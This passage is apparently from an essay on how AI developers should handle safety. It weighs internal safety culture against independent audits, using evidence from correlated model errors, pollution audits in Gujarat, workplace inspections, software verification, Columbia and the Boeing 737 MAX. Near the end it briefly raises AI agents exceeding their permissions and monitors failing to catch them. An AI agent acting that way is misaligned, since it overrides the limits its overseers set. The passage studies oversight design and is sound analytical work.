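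Hossain and colleagues also estimate that a panel of *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Six frontier models were equivalent to only 1.9, but adding five weaker models, which made different mistakes, raised this to 3.8. This mixed panel of eleven was still right less often than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% compared with 93.3%), because the weaker models' lower skill outweighed the benefit of their different mistakes.

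Other tasks show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests that overlapping training data may be one cause. None of these tasks involves searching for dangerous faults, so the exact figures may not apply to that work.

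Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much safety can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but they are no better than one safeguard if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of them share ways of failing. One general way of failing is that a developer may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable product. Checks carried out by people could also fail together. If money runs short, a chief executive can cut engineers' testing time and the safety team's budget at once, but has less power over an outsider with separate funds.

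### Hazards that take specialists

An engineer can see that a model's answer about growing a dangerous virus looks detailed, but only someone with laboratory experience can judge whether the method would work and whether the answer supplies a step that amateurs usually get wrong. Without such a person, a product team may release a model that would substantially help a killer, or may block textbook biology that students need. Williams and Scurrell make a similar point about users, arguing that internal teams working to a deadline have little reason to bring in experts on children, mental illness or old age.

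A dedicated safety function also gives people time for safety work. When a deadline approaches, engineers with a feature to finish are likely to postpone unscheduled safety work. Specialists whose main task is safety can continue, and they can follow one kind of fault from model to model after the product teams have moved on. *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's five habits don't include a safety executive with real power outside the chain of production and business managers, a feature that other writers on these organisations consider important.

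The need for specialists is a strong argument for dedicated expertise, but it supports independent checks mainly where the knowledge is secret or spread across several companies. A company can hire a virologist and put her on the product team, although a lone specialist among engineers has nobody who can check her reasoning. Some knowledge about weapons is secret, so a company may be able to test for it only with a government's help. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works with several developers can recognise a pattern across them and pass on solutions.

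### People who are not customers

Customers can punish a company that harms them, but many of the people at risk from AI are not customers. Williams and Scurrell describe a finance employee who transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The employer could not have protected itself by refusing to buy the software that made the imitations. They also cite allegations that an insurer denied elderly patients care after a hospital stay by using predictive algorithms that the patients had no part in choosing.

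A company can rationally accept a risk that everyone else should refuse. Suppose a release will earn $200 million but has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If the company is worth $10 billion and cannot lose more than that, its expected loss is only $100 million, so the release is profitable. The expected damage to everyone is $1 billion, five times the earnings. The company would make the same decision even if it had estimated the risk perfectly, so more engineering skill would not change it.

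A supporter of the culture view can object that AI also benefits people who are not customers, through new medicines for instance, and that outside reviewers don't represent them either, since nobody elected the evaluator that a developer hires. This objection is partly right, and it limits what a private auditor can contribute, but it doesn't leave the decision with the builders. Dulac and colleagues cite Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who called questions about acceptable risk *trans-scientific* because engineers can supply information about them but cannot settle them. Builders may know best how likely an accident is and still have no special claim to decide how much danger strangers should bear. If anyone has such a claim, it is probably a legislature, a court or a regulator that answers to the public.

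### What outsiders can verify

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system cannot see how the developer's engineers work, or whether those who raise objections are heard or reprimanded. Any developer can say that safety is everyone's job. Brundage and colleagues warn that when buyers cannot check such claims, the result is *adverse selection*, in which careful developers pay for precautions while careless ones make the same claims at lower cost. Buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay more for care, so careful developers lose business or drop their precautions. Independently verified evidence would help buyers tell which developers are careful.

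Why not judge developers by their results instead? This works for common faults, but a record without disasters is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a company has made 30 releases without a disaster, that each release had the same chance *p* of causing one, and that the outcomes were independent of each other. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. If *p* is 1%, a clean record has a 74% chance, and if *p* is 5%, it still has a 21% chance. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

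*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After 30 clean releases, the upper bound on the chance of disaster per release is still about 10%. The true chance may be far smaller, but the company cannot establish that from its record alone. It would need about 300 clean releases to bring the bound below 1%.

The assumption that releases are alike and independent is doubtful. A new model may be able to do harm that its predecessors could not, which makes the old record less relevant. Better safeguards may reduce the risk. If all the models share a fault that only an unusual event would trigger, 30 releases may provide little more evidence than one. Dulac and colleagues quote Karlene Roberts's definition of a high-reliability organisation as one that has avoided catastrophe on the order of tens of thousands of occasions when it could have happened. Ten thousand clean trials would put the upper bound on the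 risk of catastrophe per trial at about 0.03%. Dulac and colleagues object that one could count an occasion every second, so almost any surviving organisation would qualify. Even so, no AI developer could claim this status based on 30 releases.

Small faults and near misses give builders better evidence than disasters do because they are much more common. The culture view rightly recommends the habit of paying attention to them. But outsiders can learn about them only if the company reports them honestly or lets someone look.

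### When added checks cause accidents

Safety checks can do harm as well as waste money. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, whatever precautions people take. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The systems he describes have two features. *Interactive complexity* means that the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part affects others before anyone can step in. Several small faults can then combine into a large accident, even if each has a backup. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. He concludes that nobody should build such a system if its accidents could be catastrophic.

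Safeguards are also parts of the system, and they can fail or interact with other parts. In 1966, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partially melted down after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the disaster.

Dulac and colleagues argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Research on high-reliability organisations had seemed to refute Perrow because both looked complex and dangerous but rarely had serious accidents. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit contact between sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when the crew could delay flights in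 bad weather. Two of those researchers, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". By contrast, the space shuttle had more than 4,000 critical components, and NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

AI developers resemble NASA more than air traffic control, because they cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. The best evidence for the culture view comes from work, such as air traffic control, that people understood unusually well. But Perrow's theory implies that independent reviewers will not foresee every interaction either. It therefore supports giving someone the power to refuse a system altogether more than it supports adding another inspector.

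The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged high-reliability research in his book *The Limits of Safety*. Its supporters believe that well-designed organisations can compensate for human weaknesses, which Sagan considered plausible. The safety record of American nuclear weapons looked excellent because no accident had ever set off a nuclear explosion, but he found a series of lesser accidents and near misses in their history. He also disputed the value of redundancy, the use of several people or devices for the same task, which high-reliability researchers recommend.

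Sagan later applied this criticism to nuclear security, warning in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan lists three ways Sagan thinks this can happen. In *common-mode error*, one failure defeats several protections, for example when an extra guard turns out to be a thief. In *social shirking*, each guard relies on the others to keep watch. In *overcompensation*, managers who feel safer take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three, including common-mode error, although a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions.

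All three could happen at an AI company. An outside evaluator with access to a model's weights is one more person who could leak them. Engineers may test less carefully if they expect reviewers to find what they miss, which is what Ball fears from safety departments. Executives may release a riskier model because a reviewer has approved it. Dulac and colleagues give Challenger as an example of such overconfidence. Its joints had two rubber seals, and the second helped convince managers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first failed. But the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too.

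Sagan's criticism applies most to reviewers who duplicate one another. It applies less to a reviewer who looks for something nobody else has examined, such as a virologist brought in by a company that employs none. A company can also discourage shirking by making the builders explain in writing, before the review, why they believe the model is safe. Any fault the reviewers then find counts against the builders' reasoning, so the builders have a reason to look for faults first.

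Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy can backfire, but they think he is too pessimistic because he considers no other remedy. Engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the design. A company that worries about what an agent might do to its internal systems could deny the agent access instead of adding a second monitor. Builders usually make such decisions, so on this point the systems engineers agree with the culture view. Engineers can also limit the damage without foreseeing its cause. A shipbuilder provides lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink, and a developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model whatever turns out to be wrong with it.

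## Trials and field studies of inspections, audits and safety culture in other industries

Evidence can partly answer how much an outside check adds, and researchers have studied the question in factories, workplaces and software projects. In the best of these studies, workplaces were chosen at random to get the check, so those with and without it were alike on average beforehand.

### Auditors that the factory does not choose

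The Indian state of Gujarat has some of the country's most polluted rivers and industrial areas. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures the pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

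Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with the regulator. They took all 473 factories in two regions that had to use private audit firms, and picked about half at random for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
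- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the study, the researchers also had readings repeated at some of the factories that had kept the old system. For fine particles from boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, and auditors had falsely reported compliance in about 29% of cases. Auditors hired by the factories therefore missed or hid roughly two in three violations. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about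 80%, which implies that auditors missed or hid roughly one violation in seven.

Some audit firms worked under both the existing scheme and the new one at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. They reported violations more often at factories in the new scheme, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining it. This is strong evidence that what reviewers report depends on who can reward or dismiss them.

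Factories in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at these factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary), or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which gave mainly the dirtiest factories reason to fear an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

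The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory in the scheme got all of them. It therefore does not establish that changing who pays the auditor would be enough on its own. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A fixed fee would do little if factories could still shop for a lenient auditor, and repeat readings would do little if a reputation for leniency still won business. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but that comparison was not randomized. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the people repeating the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

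### More frequent inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another trial that the same researchers ran with the regulator at the same time. Government inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of factories twice as often as before, but compliance rose only slightly. The factories did not pay these inspectors, so independent pay was evidently not enough.

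In the 2014 working paper on the trial, Duflo and colleagues report that factories in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. When inspectors choose where to go, they concentrate on the factories they expect to be worst. Half of all factories receive less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest may receive ten. Using a simulation based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which factories were polluting, so better measurements would help it choose which to visit.

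Neither the trial of honest audits nor the trial of more frequent inspections raised compliance by much. The audits reduced pollution because they gave the regulator accurate readings from the extreme polluters, most of which the extra inspections missed. A company or government that judged the inspection trial by its number of inspections and citations could have thought it a success.

Random inspections did better in California, where they reduced worker injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 employers that the state's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar employers that were eligible but not chosen. The random choice matters because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which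 describes a similar trial by the federal safety agency, warns that this can make ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces very inaccurate.

The inspected employers had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or company survival, but with 818 employers they could have missed a small loss of jobs. Managers at inspected companies may also have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. That could explain part of the fall in reported injuries, but it is less likely to explain the fall in costs, because serious injuries account for much of the cost and are hard to conceal.

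The result may understate what inspections do. Every employer in the study knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison measures the effect of an actual visit but not the effect of the threat of one. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel later studied a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random. They reported in 2023 that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9% over five years, and estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. This agrees with the finding from Gujarat that which sites are inspected matters as much as the number of visits.

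Random visits may have achieved more in California because employers save money when fewer workers are hurt, so an inspector may only have to point out a hazard that the employer already has reason to remove. A factory, by contrast, gains nothing by cleaning the water it discharges into a river. If this is the explanation, outside advice may be enough for hazards that cost the company money, but hazards that mainly hurt people outside the company need penalties as well. The studies did not test this explanation, and the two places differ in many other ways.

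### Trained auditors and familiar ones

Many large clothing and electronics brands send auditors to check wages, working hours and safety at factories they buy from but do not own. Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Summarizing Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, they report that audit teams recorded fewer violations when their members had less training or experience, when all the members were men, when the team had visited the supplier before, and when the supplier had paid for the audit.

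The findings on training and experience support the argument for specialists, and the finding on payment agrees with the trial in Gujarat. But nobody returned to the factories to repeat the audits, so although a longer list of violations usually suggests a more thorough auditor, it could also come from one who writes up trivial faults. The auditors also weren't assigned at random. A brand may send its best auditors to the suppliers it trusts least, and a team on its second visit may find fewer violations because the factory has fixed those from the first. Researchers can adjust only for the differences that appear in their records.

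The finding about repeat visits bears on how well a reviewer should know the company. A returning team knows where to look, which ought to help it find more. If it records fewer problems instead, either the factory has improved or the auditors have become more lenient. A brand could find out which by sending a new team to some factories, chosen at random, for the second visit.

Recording a violation does not correct it, and a brand that receives a bad report on a factory may keep buying from it because its prices are low. In Gujarat, by contrast, an audit could lead to closure. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, start from the suspicion that companies adopt codes of conduct and monitor their suppliers mainly to protect their own reputations. They found that monitoring is more likely to be accompanied by better working conditions in some circumstances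 than in others.

### Safety culture and injuries

Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking staff about it. They use the term *safety climate* for employees' perceptions of how much priority safety gets at work, for example whether a supervisor would accept a delay to fix a hazard. In a 2009 meta-analysis of many earlier studies, Michael Christian and colleagues found that, of the factors they examined, the climate within a work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries, stronger than workers' own knowledge or motivation. On its face this is good evidence for the culture view, since it suggests that shared priorities matter more than individual knowledge.

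But a correlation doesn't show which factor causes the other. Employees may conclude after an accident that their managers don't care about safety, and they may rate a company well because it has been lucky enough to avoid accidents. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, and some questionnaires exaggerated the relationship by including questions about matters other than climate. Workers' views of whether management was committed to safety predicted injuries most reliably of all the parts of climate.

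Culture may still affect safety, but these results make surveys a poor way to certify a company's culture. A company that has never had a serious accident will tend to score well whether or not it is careful.

A trial can establish the direction of cause by changing the culture first. In one that Dov Zohar published in 2002, researchers repeatedly asked workers how often their supervisor had discussed safety with them, and gave each supervisor in the treatment group weekly feedback based on the answers. The supervisors' managers saw the same information and used it to make clear that safety came before speed or schedules. The supervisors in the treatment group began to talk about safety more often, while those in the control group did not change. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and the workers' view of the safety climate improved. Zohar and Gil Luria reported in 2003 that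 a similar method had improved safe behaviour at other workplaces.

Managers can therefore change a safety culture on purpose, and injuries can fall as a result. This supports the culture view more directly than any survey does. But the method also required people outside the work group to collect information about its supervisors and report it to someone with authority over them. This is a mild form of the checking that the strongest version of the culture view rejects. The trials measured minor injuries and visible habits such as wearing earplugs, which give a supervisor something to correct every day. Like the research on aircraft carriers, they can't show what a good culture achieves without outside checks.

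### Independent checks on software

Software is closer to AI than factory waste is, but the evidence on it is much thinner. In *independent verification and validation*, people other than the developers check a program during development. They check whether each stage meets the requirements set at the start, and whether the finished program does what users need. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) quotes an engineering standard that distinguishes three kinds of independence. The checkers should form their own understanding of the problem (technical independence), choose for themselves what to examine and report (managerial independence), and have a budget that the developers cannot cut (financial independence).

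*Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment on this method funded by NASA's Langley Research Center. Two groups built a program from the same requirements, but only one had independent checkers. According to Arthur and Nance, people who were not independent checked the other group's work. The group with independent checkers found errors a full phase earlier and needed about half as much effort to remove them. Its finished program was also "substantially more robust", according to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a technical report on what appears to be the same experiment.

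However, the experiment had only one group of each kind. If one group happened to have better programmers, its results would look like an effect of the checkers. Even hundreds of recorded errors per group would not show whether the programmers or the checkers made the difference.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had less success. Around 1980 it added independent checkers to two projects that developed ground software for satellites, and Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compares them with two similar projects that had finished earlier. The share of recorded errors that came from unclear or misread requirements was 84 to 90% lower with the checkers. But the checkers did not reduce complex design errors, and the finished programs had no fewer faults in use than the earlier ones. Page called the experiment "a management headache", and the two projects cost about 85% more than the earlier pair,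 mainly because work with the checkers, along with some other problems, slowed the developers down. The earlier pair seems to have been unusually cheap, and the increase was nearer 50% when compared with Page's average for such projects.

This result suggests that an added check does not always help, but it too comes from very few projects. The checkers worked for the same contractor as the developers, so their managerial and financial independence was doubtful. Page also says that his organisation made many mistakes because it was using the method for the first time. He still expected independent checks to pay for themselves on larger projects and on software that runs aboard spacecraft, where faults are harder to tolerate.

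Both experiments suggest that outsiders are good at noticing unclear or wrong requirements, which builders may overlook because they all read the document in the same way. These errors are also worth catching early. At Goddard, an error found after the final tests had begun cost four to five times as much to correct as one found before. Arthur and Nance cite an earlier study by Radatz, who estimated that checkers who start when the programmers begin writing code recover 20 to 28% of their own cost through such savings, while those who start with the requirements recover 92 to 180%. Goddard's experience shows that such estimates are unreliable, but the reason for starting early is sound.

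### What carries over to AI companies

The trial in Gujarat offers the most useful lesson for AI companies, because it changed auditors' incentives and then measured whether they reported truthfully. Auditors there missed or hid most violations when the companies they audited picked and paid them, which is also the arrangement when an AI developer hires its own evaluator. Frontier evaluators may be more reliable because they are few and well known, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may discipline a concentrated market better than a crowded one. But they add that recent American history shows reputation alone isn't enough even in a concentrated market, and elsewhere they point to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated.

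AI evaluation could adopt most of the four changes. For example, a common fund could pay evaluators, and a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all qualified to take the same readings, but very few organisations can test a model for knowledge of biological weapons. A random draw might give that work to a specialist in cyberattacks, and the study of supply chains suggests that this loss of expertise would make the testing less effective. The fund could instead choose at random among evaluators qualified for each test.

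Repeating a test would show whether the first evaluator reported the result honestly, but not whether the test was the right one. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, so they would have missed a poison that neither had thought to look for. This limitation is more serious in AI, because developers and their critics still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them, whereas Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an established way to measure it. If two evaluators use the same inadequate test, their agreement proves little. The experience with software requirements suggests that outsiders would be more useful if they could question what the tests should measure before anyone runs them.

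Most of these studies also concern harms that happen often. California had enough injuries for researchers to detect a 9% difference between two groups of 409 employers. Nobody could run such a trial for AI disasters. Suppose that a serious disaster happens at 1% of companies each year, and that inspections reduce this by 9%, to 0.91%. The number of companies a trial would need in each group, *n*, depends on the two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly:

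*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 183,000

Even if inspections halved the risk, the trial would need about 4,700 companies in each group to detect the effect. There are far too few frontier developers for a trial that size. The culture view has the same problem, so no trial could show that better habits had prevented a disaster at an AI company.

Researchers could study more common events instead, such as agents that exceed their permissions, monitors that fail to detect this, or employees who raise a concern and get no answer. An AI company could try Zohar's method on its own research teams by asking engineers every week whether their manager had discussed a safety problem with them. But fewer small failures might not mean fewer large ones, because a team may focus on whatever its managers count.

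Counts of such events are also easy to misread. In Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution at factories in the new scheme than at other factories, although the factories in the scheme were polluting less. Anyone who read only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the scheme made pollution worse. An AI company that gives evaluators real independence should likewise expect its published record to look worse at first than the records of companies that don't. Customers or regulators who compare only the number of reported faults will penalise the company for having independent evaluators.

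## Accident investigations, and the examples of Tesla and SpaceX

Disasters are too rare to study in trials, so most knowledge of their causes comes from investigating them one at a time. An investigator can read internal emails, interview the people involved and sometimes find out who knew about a fault and why they did nothing.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Hot air entered through the hole during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's organisation and history as to the foam.

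The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. Engineers at first treated this as a serious danger, but as shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to regard it as damage to repair between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says she wrote most of the board's chapter on this history. The process begins when a part does something its design does not allow. Engineers study the problem, conclude that the vehicle can tolerate it and approve the next flight. If that flight lands safely, they take this as evidence that they were right. When a worse case occurs, they compare it with earlier cases instead of the original design, so the limit of what they accept keeps moving. Nobody has to break a rule or ignore a danger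 they believe in. Vaughan had found the same pattern in the decisions about the rubber seals whose failure destroyed Challenger in 1986.

The safe landings were poor evidence of safety. Investigators knew of seven flights, including Columbia's last, that had lost foam from the same part of the tank. NASA had noticed only four of the six earlier cases at the time. Even if each foam loss had a 15% chance of destroying the shuttle, four safe landings in a row would happen about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). People who rely on learning from real use can make the same mistake unless they also ask how badly each event could have ended.

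The launch schedule made it harder to stop and ask questions. In October 2002, foam from the same area fell during another launch. For the first time, managers did not classify a known loss of foam from that area as an anomaly. They told engineers to find the cause, but set the deadline after the next launch and then moved it to after Columbia's launch. NASA was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Senior managers denied that the date put undue pressure on anyone. Workers disagreed, and the board found that the evidence supported the workers. John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS that the shuttle programme had lost 40% of its budget and 40% of its workforce in the 1990s so that NASA could fund other work.

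Many engineers acted as supporters of the culture view would want. They saw the foam strike on video the day after launch, formed working groups without being told to and asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They then told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but the engineers could not show this without the pictures. The engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, whereas NASA normally expected them to prove that a flight was safe. The team's briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission received a three-minute version. Their chair, Linda Ham, was also due to manage launch preparations for the next flight, which an investigation of the foam might have delayed.

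So good habits among working engineers were not enough, because the managers with the power to act did not share them. A defender of the culture view can fairly reply that a safety culture has to include managers. But managers are the people in a company least likely to be corrected by their subordinates, and NASA's managers sincerely believed that their culture was good. They told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", much as a sailor can on an aircraft carrier.

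### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they listened and agreed, and it blamed their silence partly on money. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. One safety official held four roles at once across the programme, a space centre and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

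This is close to the department without power that Musk describes, but the board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority, not abolish the department. The authority would be funded by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only it could waive a technical requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, in a report by Warwick for Flight International.

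Under this arrangement, the people judging the foam loss of October 2002 would have had no launch date to meet, and so one less motive for accepting the risk. They might still have judged it wrongly, because they would have worked from the same data and NASA understood the foam poorly.

Outsiders had been giving similar advice for 17 years. The commission on Challenger called for independent safety oversight in 1986. Government auditors reported in 1990 that safety offices still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys", so that no shuttle could fly without its consent. These reviewers diagnosed the problem well but could not enforce their advice. NASA made some changes but never gave its safety staff the independence the reviewers wanted.

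Not all outside reviewers were as perceptive. In 1996 the independent panel that Congress created after an earlier fire concluded that handing more shuttle work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, a different team warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's ability to manage risk.

Before each launch, every responsible party signed a certificate that the shuttle was ready. The board also thought this consensus in effect made no one accountable. The same problem can arise at a company that makes safety everyone's job without deciding who is accountable for each risk.

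NASA's response shows how hard such problems are to fix. An independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. On that flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a different part of the tank, and NASA again grounded the shuttles to redesign it.

### The Navy's submarine programme

The board contrasted NASA with organisations that had good records, including the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The Navy started the programme two months after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It covers a limited set of hazards, mainly those that could flood a submarine or stop it from surfacing. If a manager wants to depart from one of its requirements, two other groups that budget pressure barely affects must approve. One has final authority over the technical requirements,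 and the other verifies compliance.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a committee of the House of Representatives in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it had lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, which had not been through SUBSAFE certification. The drop is striking, but submarines also improved in other ways over the same decades. Scorpion is also a single case, and nobody knows for certain why it sank.

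The submarine service fits neither view of safety neatly. In the Navy's separate programme for nuclear reactors, which the board also admired, responsibility for safety lies with the engineers who own the technical requirements, not with an oversight office. Those engineers are independent of the managers who own the budget and the schedule. The programme also works on its culture. Its leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody dissents, managers must carry out the critical examination themselves. It has trained thousands of its people in the lessons of Challenger. Because the programme combines the two approaches, the board's comparison can't show how well either the culture or the separation of authority would have worked alone.

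The board's only numerical comparison is of rocket failure rates. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that works for the government, independently verifies the US Air Force's launches from design to flight. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The board credits independent verification with significantly reducing engineering errors. But verification wasn't assigned at random, and the Air Force may also have bought more mature rockets and spent more on each launch, so the true effect could be much smaller than the fivefold difference in failure rates.

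### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

NASA's safety staff depended on the programme they checked. At Boeing, company employees carried out some of the regulator's own checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' staff do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing's staff know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and the FAA would need many more engineers to replace them, but Boeing pays their salaries.

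Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading activated it repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Years before the crashes, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response time of four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the simulator result, and the rules did not require it to.

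The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff also found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one case, an employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

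After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency still let it fly while Boeing worked on a fix. In this case, more independent information did not lead to a safer decision. Passing a formal test also gives little reassurance if nobody has tested the assumption that fails. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee's staff criticized the regulations because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice.

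Delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, because American airlines became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated a great deal of certification work. The crashes are better evidence that delegation becomes dangerous when the delegates have reason to fear their employer and the regulator has stopped checking them closely.

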